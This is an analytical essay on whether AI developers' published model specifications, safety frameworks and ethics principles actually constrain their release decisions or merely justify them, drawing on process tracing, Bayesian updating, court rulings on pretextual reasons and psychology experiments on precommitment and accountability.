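# Do written ethical rationales constrain AI developers' decisions or only justify them?

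## The documents, the decisions they address and the dispute

AI companies publish documents that give moral reasons for what they build. Some describe how a model should behave, some set out which dangers call for which precautions, and others list general principles such as fairness or benefit to humanity. The dispute is about whether these reasons change what a company trains, releases or sells, or mostly justify choices it had already made on other grounds.

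One decision developers face is whether to release a model. In *Path to Astra*, an announcement of 1 September 2026, OpenAI said it had concluded that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was therefore the first OpenAI model to be labelled Critical under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and needed stronger safeguards.

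Here a written rule seems to have constrained the release of a powerful model. But two weeks earlier Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported that OpenAI was rewriting that same framework as Astra neared the threshold, and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. The framework may have made OpenAI pay for safeguards it would otherwise have skipped, or OpenAI may have been willing to buy them anyway after the security breach and used the framework to justify them.

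### Three kinds of document

A model specification states how a company's AI models should behave. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) reports that only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, publish stand-alone texts of this kind for use in training. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution for its Claude models. Employees write most of both texts, with some outside consultation, and no independent body settles disputes over what the texts mean.

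The two companies describe the drafting differently. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that any employee may propose a change, that dozens have contributed text, and that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the result. It does not specify whose refusal would stop a change. Claude's constitution has named lead authors. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues count several Claude models among the contributors and expect to revise the text as their understanding improves. It is less clear who must agree to a revision. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not addressed this point. He asked for a modest promise to consult Amanda Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to announce publicly any decision to override either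 of them.

Both specifications mainly address what to train a model to do, and both are limited in scope. Claude's constitution applies to Anthropic's mainline, general-access models but not fully to some specialised ones. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), speaking in a personal capacity, said that such a text would ideally also cover research models and the models a company uses internally. OpenAI presents the Model Spec as a description of the model, not the whole product, but the document includes a few promises about features, such as not tuning answers for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

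A safety framework is a company's policy on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. It mainly concerns release decisions and sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company has promised to act. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of it between September 2023 and May 2026. The wording can leave much to the company's judgment. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since superseded, covered the case where a model needed stricter safeguards that Anthropic could not yet put in place. Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Anthropic itself was to judge what was acceptable.

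That version also provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer. The chief executive and this officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed so that its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the right to receive regular briefings, request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, but none of these powers allows it to veto a release.

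Ethics principles are shorter and more general. OpenAI (2026) has five, beginning with "democratization", and says they shape how it builds AI and how it engages in public policy. Principles this general do not settle particular decisions, so a company that wants to apply them may set up an ethics review, in which people judge whether a proposed project is morally acceptable. Reviewers' power to act on their judgment varies. In 2019 Google announced an outside council of philosophers, engineers and policy experts to check its projects against its AI principles. Munn points out in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022) that the council would have had no power to veto or halt anything.

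An outsider learns rather little about what happens inside a company from reading its principles. Researchers interviewed 23 managers responsible for AI ethics at major companies between late 2017 and early 2019. They concluded in Ohio State University's *What is ‘ethical AI’ and how can companies achieve it?* that the work was less about matching principles to actions than about building management processes that could spot and reduce threats.

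Decisions about customers mostly fall under a companion text, the usage policy, which is more a set of rules for buyers than a statement of the seller's ethics. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), part of a yearly revision, gathered scattered prohibitions into a new section on deceptive campaigns, after the company had seen state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. A usage policy becomes relevant to the dispute when a company gives moral reasons for refusing a sale.

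### Rules and the reasons for them

A written normative rationale records the moral reasons for a rule or decision. For example, Claude's constitution gives both a rule about human oversight and the rationale for it, and Anthropic could delete the rationale without changing the rule's wording. The rule is that Claude must not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, even when its own ethical judgment points the other way. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that current models can behave harmfully because of mistaken beliefs or flawed values, and that people need to be able to step in when that happens. It adds that the reason is not that safety ultimately matters more than ethics.

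Askell and colleagues favour explaining rules because a model may generalise badly from a rule it does not understand. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even where this did the person no good, Claude might become an entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. On this view the reasons are written mainly for the model, whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec primarily for people (employees, users, developers and policymakers). The difference matters because reasons addressed to Claude might improve its conduct without restricting the people who run Anthropic.

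Some of the reasons in these texts are not moral ones. The Model Spec's opening goals include maintaining OpenAI's "license to operate" as well as preventing serious harm. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's more specific guidelines for Claude reflect commercial viability, legal constraints and reputation. McMullan and Frazier suspect that fear of liability or the need for a useful product may explain why the Model Spec and Claude's constitution agree where they do, for instance on care with legal and medical advice. They find the companies' distinctive values where the documents differ, such as on white lies, which they read the Model Spec as sometimes permitting and the constitution as almost always forbidding. If they are right, the moral reason given for a provision is poor evidence of why the company adopted it when any commercial operator would adopt the same provision.

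### Constraint and justification

A text constrains a decision if the decision would probably have been different without it, and merely justifies the decision if the company would have made the same one anyway. Applying this test to Astra means imagining an OpenAI that faced the same model, breach, customers and regulators in September 2026 but had never adopted a Preparedness Framework. If that company would have released Astra with weaker safeguards, the framework constrained the release.

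A document can merely justify a decision without anyone acting in bad faith. A company's leaders may sincerely believe and act on every reason they publish, but if their values would have led them to the same decision without the document, it did not constrain them. The definitions apply to individual decisions, not whole documents, so the same framework might constrain one release decision and merely justify the next.

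Here too, a threshold might force a delay because it is precise and public, while the ethical rationale above it has no effect. To find out whether the rationale had an effect, we have to imagine the company with the same rule but no stated reasons. Without those reasons, the company might have read the rule more narrowly in a case the drafters had not foreseen, or dropped it sooner when it became expensive.

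### The dispute

Critics say the texts do little except help the companies' reputations. Munn, the bluntest of them, argues that words such as "beneficence" and "justice" have no agreed content, so a company can define them to suit product features and business goals it has already chosen. Munn adds that the industry and engineering courses pay little attention to ethics, and that nobody is penalized for breaking the principles. The complaint about vague words is a charge of mere justification in the sense just defined, because the company makes its decision before it defines the words.

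Some of the evidence that Munn cites fits the counterfactual test quite well because it compares people who have the text with people who lack it. In an experiment by McNamara and colleagues, software engineering students and professional developers explicitly told to consider a professional code of ethics behaved no differently from a control group. But the subjects were individuals with a professional association's code. Executives are in a different position when their own company has published the policy and journalists can quote it back at them.

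The critics' charge is usually called ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing. Ben Wagner made an early version of it in a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, use the term for cases where ethics becomes a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. They searched 424 articles that OpenAI had posted on its website up to July 2025 and found "ethics" or a related word in only 16, whereas "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. These counts are good evidence about OpenAI's vocabulary but weak evidence about its decisions, because a company can give moral reasons under the heading of safety and act on reasons it never labels as ethics.

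The charge of ethics washing combines the claim that the texts leave products unchanged with the claim that they help companies put off legislation. The second could be true whatever happens to the products, since companies might still use a text with no effect on engineers to persuade a parliament to wait. When Munn's article appeared in 2022, neither the RSP nor the Model Spec existed, and its targets were mostly lists of principles. Its complaint about vagueness has less force against a framework with defined thresholds and a responsible officer, but its complaint about penalties carries over much better, because the company that would have to obey the framework can also amend it.

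The companies say their documents shape their models. Anthropic states that the constitution "directly shapes Claude's behavior", partly because Claude uses it to produce and rank training material, and treats it as the final authority with which all other training and instructions should agree. Both points appear again in the version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* that was online in late November 2026. OpenAI also argues that published rules affect the company itself because they "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit".

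Anthropic's claim is about the constitution's effect on the model, so even if true, it does not show that the text constrains Anthropic's decisions. If Anthropic had already decided what Claude should be like, the constitution may only carry that decision into training. OpenAI similarly says that much of the writing of its Model Spec is "translation" of existing work on behaviour and policy into simpler language, and the Spec usually describes behaviour no more than about three months ahead of the present. When training produces a model that departs from the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug, but it may fix either the behaviour or the Spec. The Spec has not constrained staff if they choose to edit it, but it may have done so if they retrain the model, provided they would not have objected to the behaviour anyway.

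In a 2021 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Paul de Laat tried to test the charge of ethics washing against 24 AI companies that had pledged principles on their websites or by joining the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit. De Laat searched the web for signs that the companies had put their principles into practice. About three of the largest had taken valuable steps, mainly by developing software tools and releasing them openly, and de Laat concluded that these three were not merely ethics washing. About ten companies had also publicly called for government regulation, mostly of high-risk uses, which counts against the idea that companies adopt principles only to avoid law.

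This is evidence that the pledges are not always empty, though three out of 24 is not many. A web search also finds only what companies choose to show. Nor does implementation prove that a pledge constrained anyone, since a large company might well have built such tools anyway because its customers wanted them. Bughin (2024) later also found thorough implementation to be uncommon. Only a fringe of large global firms had built responsible-AI practices extensively into their operations, and social pressure pushed firms towards "saying" more than doing. Sociologists call such a lasting gap between formal policy and daily practice "decoupling".

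A third view is that a text a company adopts largely for show can come to bind it later, as employees join because of it, outsiders quote it, and dropping it becomes embarrassing. Mowshowitz describes a similar mechanism at Anthropic, though he does not accuse the company of writing its constitution for show. He thinks the company is "more committed to this than they look", and predicts that the constitution and public discussion of it will spread through the data on which future models train, leaving Anthropic no clean way to replace it quietly. Anthropic could still replace it openly and accept the criticism.

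A company can also loosen the text instead, until it matches what the company was going to do. The research organisation GovAI considered this danger in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, when Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026. GovAI judged it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

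## Working out what would show that a document changed a decision

We can't observe what OpenAI would have done if it had never adopted a Preparedness Framework, so we have to judge whether the framework constrained the Astra release from evidence left by the actual decision. Political scientists have the same difficulty when they ask why a particular war broke out. Their usual method for single events is process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes it as a search for diagnostic evidence, which helps distinguish one explanation from another. The investigator lists the competing explanations, works out what evidence to expect if each were true, and looks for that evidence.

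One of Collier's examples resembles the dispute about AI companies. Nina Tannenwald argued that horror at the use of nuclear weapons in the Second World War created a taboo, which helps explain why the United States did not use them in later crises. Tannenwald had to establish that this horror occurred, how widespread it was and whether it amounted to a taboo before weighing the taboo against other explanations of why American leaders held back.

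### Four tests

Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, classifies evidence by how certain we would be to find it if an explanation were true and how hard it would be to account for otherwise. Combining these two criteria gives four tests. In the examples below, a company has postponed a model, and the claim is that its safety framework constrained that decision.

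| Test | Example of evidence | If we find it | If it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The company's announcement of the delay cites the framework | The claim gains a little | The claim loses a little |
| Hoop | The framework existed before the company chose to delay | The claim survives | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | In a private message, the chief executive wants to launch but gives way because of the framework | The claim gains strong support | The claim loses little |
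| Doubly decisive | In a full recording of the only meeting about the launch, executives change their minds because of the framework | The claim holds and its rivals fail | The claim fails |

Van Evera named the tests and illustrates most of them with crimes. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun just after a shooting is very probably guilty, but a suspect without one may be guilty too. A claim must jump through a hoop to stay in contention, as a murder suspect must at least have been in the state on the day of the murder.

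Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, because the same evidence can belong to different tests depending on what we already believe. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", a horse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. If hardly anyone would carry such a knife, it nearly proves that he meant to harm the horse. Otherwise, it is only weak evidence. Similarly, a company's statement that its framework forced a delay is weaker evidence if the company habitually gives that reason for delays with other causes.

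Doubly decisive evidence is rare, and Van Evera concedes that most testable predictions are straws in the wind. Several weak tests can still make a good case, especially when hoop tests have eliminated the alternatives. Holmes uses hoop tests to clear two human suspects and concludes that the horse killed the trainer, although the direct evidence against the horse is modest.

### Signs of constraint and rival explanations

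An investigator can start with dates, because a text can hardly have constrained a decision that came before it. Psychologists have also tested in experiments whether it matters if people give their reasons before or after choosing. OpenAI's framework existed before the Astra decision, so it passes this hoop test. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, so an investigator would need to know which version the staff applied.

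The text must also be specific enough to forbid something. Van Evera criticizes theories that fit every possible event, because no evidence could count against them, and some ethics principles have the same defect. A company can say it acted to benefit humanity whether it releases a model or withholds it. An early release is much harder to justify under a rule that a model above a certain threshold stays unreleased until named safeguards are working.

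If a document changed a decision, people inside the company should have cited it while the decision was still open. Van Evera reasons the same way about wars, arguing that if commercial competition causes them, leaders who choose war should talk about commerce. If a safety officer quoted the document to an executive eager to launch, that is good evidence of constraint. A press release quoting it afterwards is much weaker evidence, because a company that was merely justifying its decision would publish one too.

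The last sign is that the company gave something up to follow the document, such as revenue or an earlier launch date. Compliance is weak evidence if the company had no reason to act otherwise. Even giving something up is not conclusive, because the company may have done it to improve its reputation.

Reputation is one of four rival explanations to check in every case, along with law, customer demand and technical unreadiness. They leave different traces:

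- If a law caused a delay, the company should have released the model on time wherever the law did not apply.
- If publicity was the cause, the decision should follow public criticism, as Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons followed employee protests, and the company's resolve may weaken when attention moves elsewhere.
- If customers wanted the change, competitors without a similar policy should have made it too.
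- If the model was not ready, it should have been failing ordinary quality tests, and the launch date would have slipped without any safety review.

A decision can have more than one cause. In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations need not exclude one another. A text constrained a decision if the other causes would not have been enough without it. If a law would have forced the same delay by itself, the framework did not constrain that decision, however sincerely the staff quoted it. But the framework did constrain the decision if legal worries had left the executives undecided and it led them to choose delay.

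### Combining the evidence

Some signs will point towards constraint and others away from it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to combine them. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × the likelihood ratio of each sign

A sign's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if the text constrained the decision, divided by the probability of seeing it if the text did not.

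The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose we begin by thinking constraint a third as likely as its absence, so that the prior odds are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. We then find an email, sent before the decision, in which a product manager complains that the framework is blocking the launch. We judge this four times likelier under constraint. We also learn that a competitor with no framework postponed a similar model in the same month. That suggests a cause common to the industry, and we judge it half as likely under constraint. The calculation is:

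1/3 × 4 × 1/2 = 2/3

The odds that the document constrained the decision are now 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. The evidence has made constraint more plausible, but the company would still probably have delayed without the document.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are independent under each hypothesis. If we suppose that the framework constrained the decision, or that it didn't, seeing the email should not change how likely the competitor's delay is. The assumption fails badly when two signs have the same origin. If a newspaper reports the email, the article adds no evidence beyond the email, so its ratio is 1. Leaving the competitor aside, the email raises the probability that the framework constrained the decision from 25% to 57%. Counting the article as a separate sign with a ratio of 4 would wrongly raise it to 84%.

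By the same arithmetic, failing to find an email like this is only weak evidence that the text did not constrain the decision. Suppose such emails become public in 8% of cases where a text constrained the decision and 2% of cases where it did not. Finding one multiplies the odds that the text constrained the decision by four. Finding none multiplies those odds by 92/98, which lowers a probability of 25% only to about 24%.

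Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, reworked Fairfield's earlier study of how unequal democracies tax economic elites, replacing the four tests with explicit Bayesian analysis. One objection is that the inputs are often guesses. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports Macartan Humphreys's reply that researchers have to make these judgements anyway, and the formula makes them transparent. A reader who began with even odds would end at 2 to 1, or 67%, on the evidence above. Both readers could compare their calculations and see that they agree about the evidence in this case but disagree about how often company documents constrain anyone.

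### How courts detect false reasons

Judges who review government decisions also have to deal with stated reasons that may not be the real ones. American courts first decide which reasons count. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), about the reorganisation of a utility holding company. The company's managers had bought 12,407 preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, was considering their reorganisation plans. The SEC found no fraud, but it would not let the managers convert those shares into stock in the new company, as other holders could. It required them to give up the shares for the purchase price plus 4% interest.

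The SEC said it was applying principles that courts had already laid down for people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The SEC also argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified the order. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground because the SEC had not relied on it when it made the decision, and the order had to be judged "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

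This rule prevents an agency from defending a decision with reasons its lawyers thought of later. The agency can still make the same decision again with better reasons, as Justice Hugo Black pointed out in dissent. The SEC reached the same result when the case went back to it, and the Supreme Court upheld the new order in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* in 1947. The SEC kept its decision after losing its original reasons, which suggests that those reasons were not essential to it. An investigator can apply the rule to companies by giving more weight to the reasons a company recorded when it decided than to those it published afterwards.

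A reason recorded at the time can still be false. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected this explanation after an unusually close review of how Ross had reached the decision.

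The file the government first gave the trial court included the Justice Department's letter of request. Ross then added a memo disclosing that Commerce had been considering the idea since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would make the request. The challengers argued that the file was incomplete, and the parties agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

The enlarged record showed that Ross began working to reinstate the question about a week after taking office, and it contained no hint that he was then interested in voting rights. Ross's policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw the task as finding "the best rationale". The director first approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only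 after Ross had contacted the Attorney General directly, and its letter drew heavily on contributions from Commerce staff. The Justice Department declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of meeting the need for data.

The Court concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived". It accepted that officials may arrive with a policy already in mind, ask lawyers to find support for it and have unstated motives as well as stated ones. But the only reason Ross had given did not explain what he had done. The refusal to discuss alternatives seems particularly telling, because a department that wanted better data would presumably have been interested in other ways to get it. Similarly, if a company says it withdrew a feature to protect children, one could check whether it took up other ways of protecting them.

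The Court also held that the decision was reasonable on the evidence before Ross. A respectable argument can therefore be a false account of why someone acted, and good moral reasoning in a company's document is little evidence that the document had any effect. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting on the question of pretext, thought the evidence for it was thin and warned that political opponents can easily make such accusations. The warning also applies to critics of AI companies, since they can find a commercial motive behind almost any product decision, and a commercial motive does not rule out a moral one.

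Evidence of this quality is scarce even in government. American law requires agencies to disclose the basis of their actions, yet the Court still called such an extensive record rare. The Chenery rule also doesn't bind every public body. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in *The Yale Law Journal*, explains that the Supreme Court regularly upholds acts of Congress on grounds that Congress never stated. Private companies generally don't have to give the public any reasons for launching a product. Outsiders mostly see their internal messages through lawsuits, official investigations and leaks. A lawsuit reaches only material relevant to a legal claim, and the parties may settle before any of it becomes public.

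### Gaps in the public record

The public cases are a biased sample. A company gains from announcing that it refused a contract on ethical grounds, but has little reason to list the projects its reviewers approved. Suppose reviewers examine 200 projects and stop two, and the company publicises both. Someone who knew only those two cases would think the reviewers strict, although they had stopped only 1% of the projects. Journalists and critics introduce the opposite bias, because broken promises make better stories than kept ones. Van Evera accepts examples chosen this way as evidence only if they at least roughly represent all the relevant cases, or if the investigator examines one in enough detail for a case study.

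A rule may also affect decisions so early that it leaves no record. Engineers who know that their company will not sell face recognition to the police may never propose it, so reviewers have nothing to veto. A review board that has never rejected a project might be powerless, or it might be seeing only projects that already comply.

Missing evidence should count more heavily the more confidently we should have expected to find it. Van Evera discusses the theory that American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 to seize the Philippines. Their diaries and private letters mention no conspiracy, but this is strong evidence against the theory only if conspirators would have written about it. Similarly, people seldom write down ideas they dropped at once, so a lack of abandoned proposals in the records is weak evidence about whether a rule worked. If a framework required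 a written risk assessment before every launch and nobody had produced one, that absence would be much stronger evidence that the requirement had not worked.

An investigator can partly correct for these gaps by asking how many projects the reviewers examined as well as how many they stopped. The investigator can also compare what staff proposed before and after the company adopted a rule. If staff largely stopped proposing face recognition for police after a ban, but staff at a similar company without a ban did not, that would be evidence that the ban constrained decisions, even if the reviewers had never vetoed anything.

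## Checking when the reasons were written

Nobody can repeat the Astra release without the Preparedness Framework to see what would change, but psychologists can run experiments on smaller decisions. They can ask some people to commit to their criteria before choosing, let others choose without doing so, and compare the results.

### Fixing the criteria first

When nobody has fixed the criteria, people can choose an option first and the criteria afterwards. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) reported six studies of hiring and college admissions in which participants let race or gender sway them, then justified their choices by inflating the importance of whatever qualifications the preferred candidate had. Someone who favors an applicant can decide that education matters most if the applicant has the better degree, or that experience matters most if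 the applicant has worked longer. Either reason is respectable, and the participants seemed unbiased even to themselves. An AI developer has the same freedom when a new model does well on one safety test and badly on another, and nobody has said in advance which test counts.

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested a remedy in 2005. Their participants assessed men and women for jobs associated with one sex, such as police chief. They judged the applicants' strengths accurately but changed their view of what the job required to suit an applicant of the preferred sex. When participants had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared, so the criteria constrained their choices.

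The bias itself has been less stable. Researchers who later repeated parts of this work with a larger sample found that male evaluators favoured women and only female evaluators showed some sign of the original pattern. Setting the criteria in advance can't remove a bias that people don't have, so the benefit must depend on how strongly they want a particular answer. That desire is presumably strong at a company with a finished model and a launch date.

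Committing first also seems to help people judge evidence. In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole (2019) asked parents and people who expected to become parents to rate scientific studies comparing day care with care at home. Participants normally rated the studies according to what they already believed, but not if they had committed to an evaluation before seeing the results. Those who had not first said which research method they trusted tended to reject whichever method produced the finding they disliked.

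Lilley and Wheaton (2024) provide some evidence on how far such a commitment reaches. In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions*, they surveyed 2,000 Americans about issues such as climate change, policing and taxes. Some participants gave their opinion after learning a relevant fact, such as NASA's count that 19 of the past 20 years were the hottest on record. Others said what they would think if the fact were true, without learning whether it was. A control group gave its opinion without considering any fact. Participants who only imagined the fact said it would change their minds, but those who learned it held much the same opinions as the control group, and they resisted most when the fact was unwelcome to their political side.

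At the end of the survey, the participants who had answered hypothetically learned the true fact and gave their real opinions. They mostly answered the same question as they had said they would, but their earlier answers made little difference on a closely related question. For example, participants who had said how the temperature record would affect their belief in climate change had not committed themselves on whether the government should take strong action against it. A week later, the earlier answers had a weaker effect even on the original question, though they still had some.

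These results are encouraging for a threshold that specifies a particular test and result, but discouraging for one that describes only a general danger. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards if its model can break into a certain kind of test network unaided. If the model fails there but breaks into a different network, the company can still persuade itself that the second result doesn't count. The fading over a week should matter less for companies, because staff can look up a written threshold, whereas the participants had to remember what they had said.

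People can also choose a general policy that differs from what they would decide case by case. In a doctoral dissertation, Munguia Gomez (2023) found that decision-makers chose policies that favoured different applicants from the ones they picked individually, and called this "the policy-people gap". If AI executives have a similar gap, a policy they wrote could change their decisions, provided they follow it when a case arrives.

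### Writing reasons for an audience

Companies write their published reasons for an audience, and this affects the reasoning too. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whose politics were liberal, conservative or unknown to them. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half afterwards.

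The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Writers who saw only one side of the issue scored low, and those who recognised competing considerations and connected them scored higher.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
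| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to face someone whose views they didn't know made people more self-critical if they wrote before taking a position and less self-critical if they wrote afterwards. Taking a position did not by itself simplify people's thinking (top row), but taking one and expecting to defend it made their thinking more one-sided. A company that publishes its reasons on launch day is in much the same situation, because it has already decided to launch and expects to defend that decision.

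Writing first did not guarantee independent thought either. Participants who knew their audience's politics shifted towards that audience's views. On a seven-point scale, with higher scores more liberal, those expecting a liberal audience averaged 5.49 and those expecting a conservative one 4.37, compared with 4.80 for those expecting no audience. AI companies usually have a good idea of what regulators, customers and their own employees want to hear. A rationale drafted early for those readers may affect the decision, but more because of what the readers are known to want than because of the argument itself.

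The same figures suggest that thoughtful reasons are not always a sign of constraint. The most self-critical group, which wrote first for an unknown audience, averaged 4.68 on the opinion scale, close to the 4.80 average of people who expected no audience. Individuals may have moved in opposite directions, but on average the extra thought barely changed opinions.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider research on when having to answer for a judgement reduces bias, has no effect or makes it worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A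 draft rationale sent to an unpredictable internal critic before anyone has promised a launch date could meet these conditions, but a blog post announcing the launch could not.

Accountability can even make it harder to abandon a mistake. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. A sceptical board may therefore not always make a company's safety commitments more effective, because it may also make executives cling to a product plan they have already defended.

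### Reading a code of ethics

A company can also give its staff a finished text and hope that reading it changes what they do. In an experiment cited by Munn, McNamara and colleagues found no effect from the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) reports that the sample was 63 students and 105 professional developers, who faced moral dilemmas from software work.

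An experiment of this size could easily have missed a small effect. If the researchers split the 168 people evenly, a simple comparison on one dilemma would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations, but would usually have missed a difference half that size. The result is therefore good evidence against a strong effect of reading the code, but little evidence either way about a weak one.

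Engineers also rarely make the decisions in dispute here. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that cares for old people. Society and its politicians decide whether such robots are acceptable, managers decide whether to build one, and a project team decides what it should do. The developers then choose details such as how to store video of the patients. A code of ethics could affect the managers' decisions without changing the developers' choices, or the reverse.

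Gogoll and colleagues, like Munn, blame vague wording. They argue that readers of a code can pick the value that suits them, or turn to the code only after acting. One survey they cite found eleven main principles across 84 documents on AI ethics, so readers have many to choose from. Their argument is conceptual and they don't measure how often either behaviour happens, but it would closely resemble that of the hiring participants who reweighted qualifications.

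A 2008 finding that moral reminders reduce cheating later failed to replicate. In the original experiment, by Nina Mazar and colleagues, participants could cheat by overstating how many number puzzles they had solved. Those who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed 1.45 fewer than those who had recalled ten books. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published 25 direct replications in 2018. In the main analysis, people reminded of the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles than the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Recalling commandments is different from consulting a policy on the decision at hand, but the failure removes a popular reason for thinking that merely having moral words in mind affects behavior.

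Research inside companies has produced less uniform results. Gogoll and colleagues report that a 2008 review by Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reached mixed conclusions about whether codes improve companies' social responsibility. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues found that once they accounted for other features of the workplace, having a code had no detectable effect on unethical choices, but employees made fewer such choices where their companies enforced the code. Enforcement may not explain the whole difference, since companies that punish violations probably differ in other ways, such as having more honest managers. Still, if most codes go unenforced, McNamara's null result is about what we should expect, because nobody in that experiment faced any consequence for ignoring the ACM code.

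### Do the experiments apply to companies?

Most of these participants decided alone and in one sitting. An AI company spends months training and testing a model, and many people with different interests influence the release. A colleague can object when an executive changes the criteria to suit a result, and a journalist can compare the decision with the published policy. Defenders of company documents can therefore argue that the experiments leave out most of what would make a text effective.

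That is a fair objection to relying on the ACM experiment, but not all the differences between laboratories and companies favour the documents. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy among staff from several advertising agencies. Having to answer for their decisions could lead them to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. In another experiment, which INFORMS reported in *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest – Sometimes* (2000), J. Edward Russo and colleagues found that auditors and salespeople distorted information in favour of whichever option was ahead. Accountability somewhat reduced the distortion among salespeople, but not among auditors.

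The second finding matters particularly for slow decisions. If people start distorting the evidence as soon as one option leads, reasons written before a decision may already be justifications for it. A company may plan a spring launch a year ahead, making release the leading option throughout testing. A safety rationale written in February, before the formal approval in March, could still be mostly a defence of the plan.

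Participants who committed to criteria also could not rewrite them, whereas a company can amend its framework, even close to a release. The experiments are therefore more useful for showing investigators where to look than for estimating how often company documents constrain decisions.

### Dates, drafts and criteria

An investigator needs to know when the company wrote the criterion, when its staff first saw relevant results, and when they made the decision. A criterion written before staff saw the results could have constrained the decision. If staff saw the results first, they may have chosen the criterion to fit the results, even if they wrote it before the formal decision.

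Publication dates are a poor guide to whether the reasons or the decision came first. OpenAI says much of the work of writing its Model Spec is translating existing work, so a published sentence may be newer than the policy it records. A company could also publish a threshold months before a release but after early tests had shown staff roughly where the model would score. Dated drafts, test plans and meeting notes are better evidence.

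A version history helps show what a company left itself free to change. Anthropic's list of eight RSP versions lets an outsider compare the text in force when testing of a model began with the text in force at its release, but it omits the drafts in between. An internal editing record could show that someone softened a requirement the day after a bad test result, but outsiders will rarely see one.

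The investigator should then check how much the criterion settled in advance. A useful criterion specifies the test, who runs it, the score that triggers action and what happens if several tests disagree. If it requires only that the company assess whether risks are acceptable, the early date means little, because staff could still decide what counted as acceptable after seeing the results.

What the drafters could foresee also matters. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants fixed their criteria without knowing whom the criteria would favour. By contrast, if executives write a threshold knowing that their next model will fall just below it, their commitment does not restrict that release. A threshold is closer to the experiment's conditions if it was written when nobody knew which model would reach it or how close the company's rivals would be by then.

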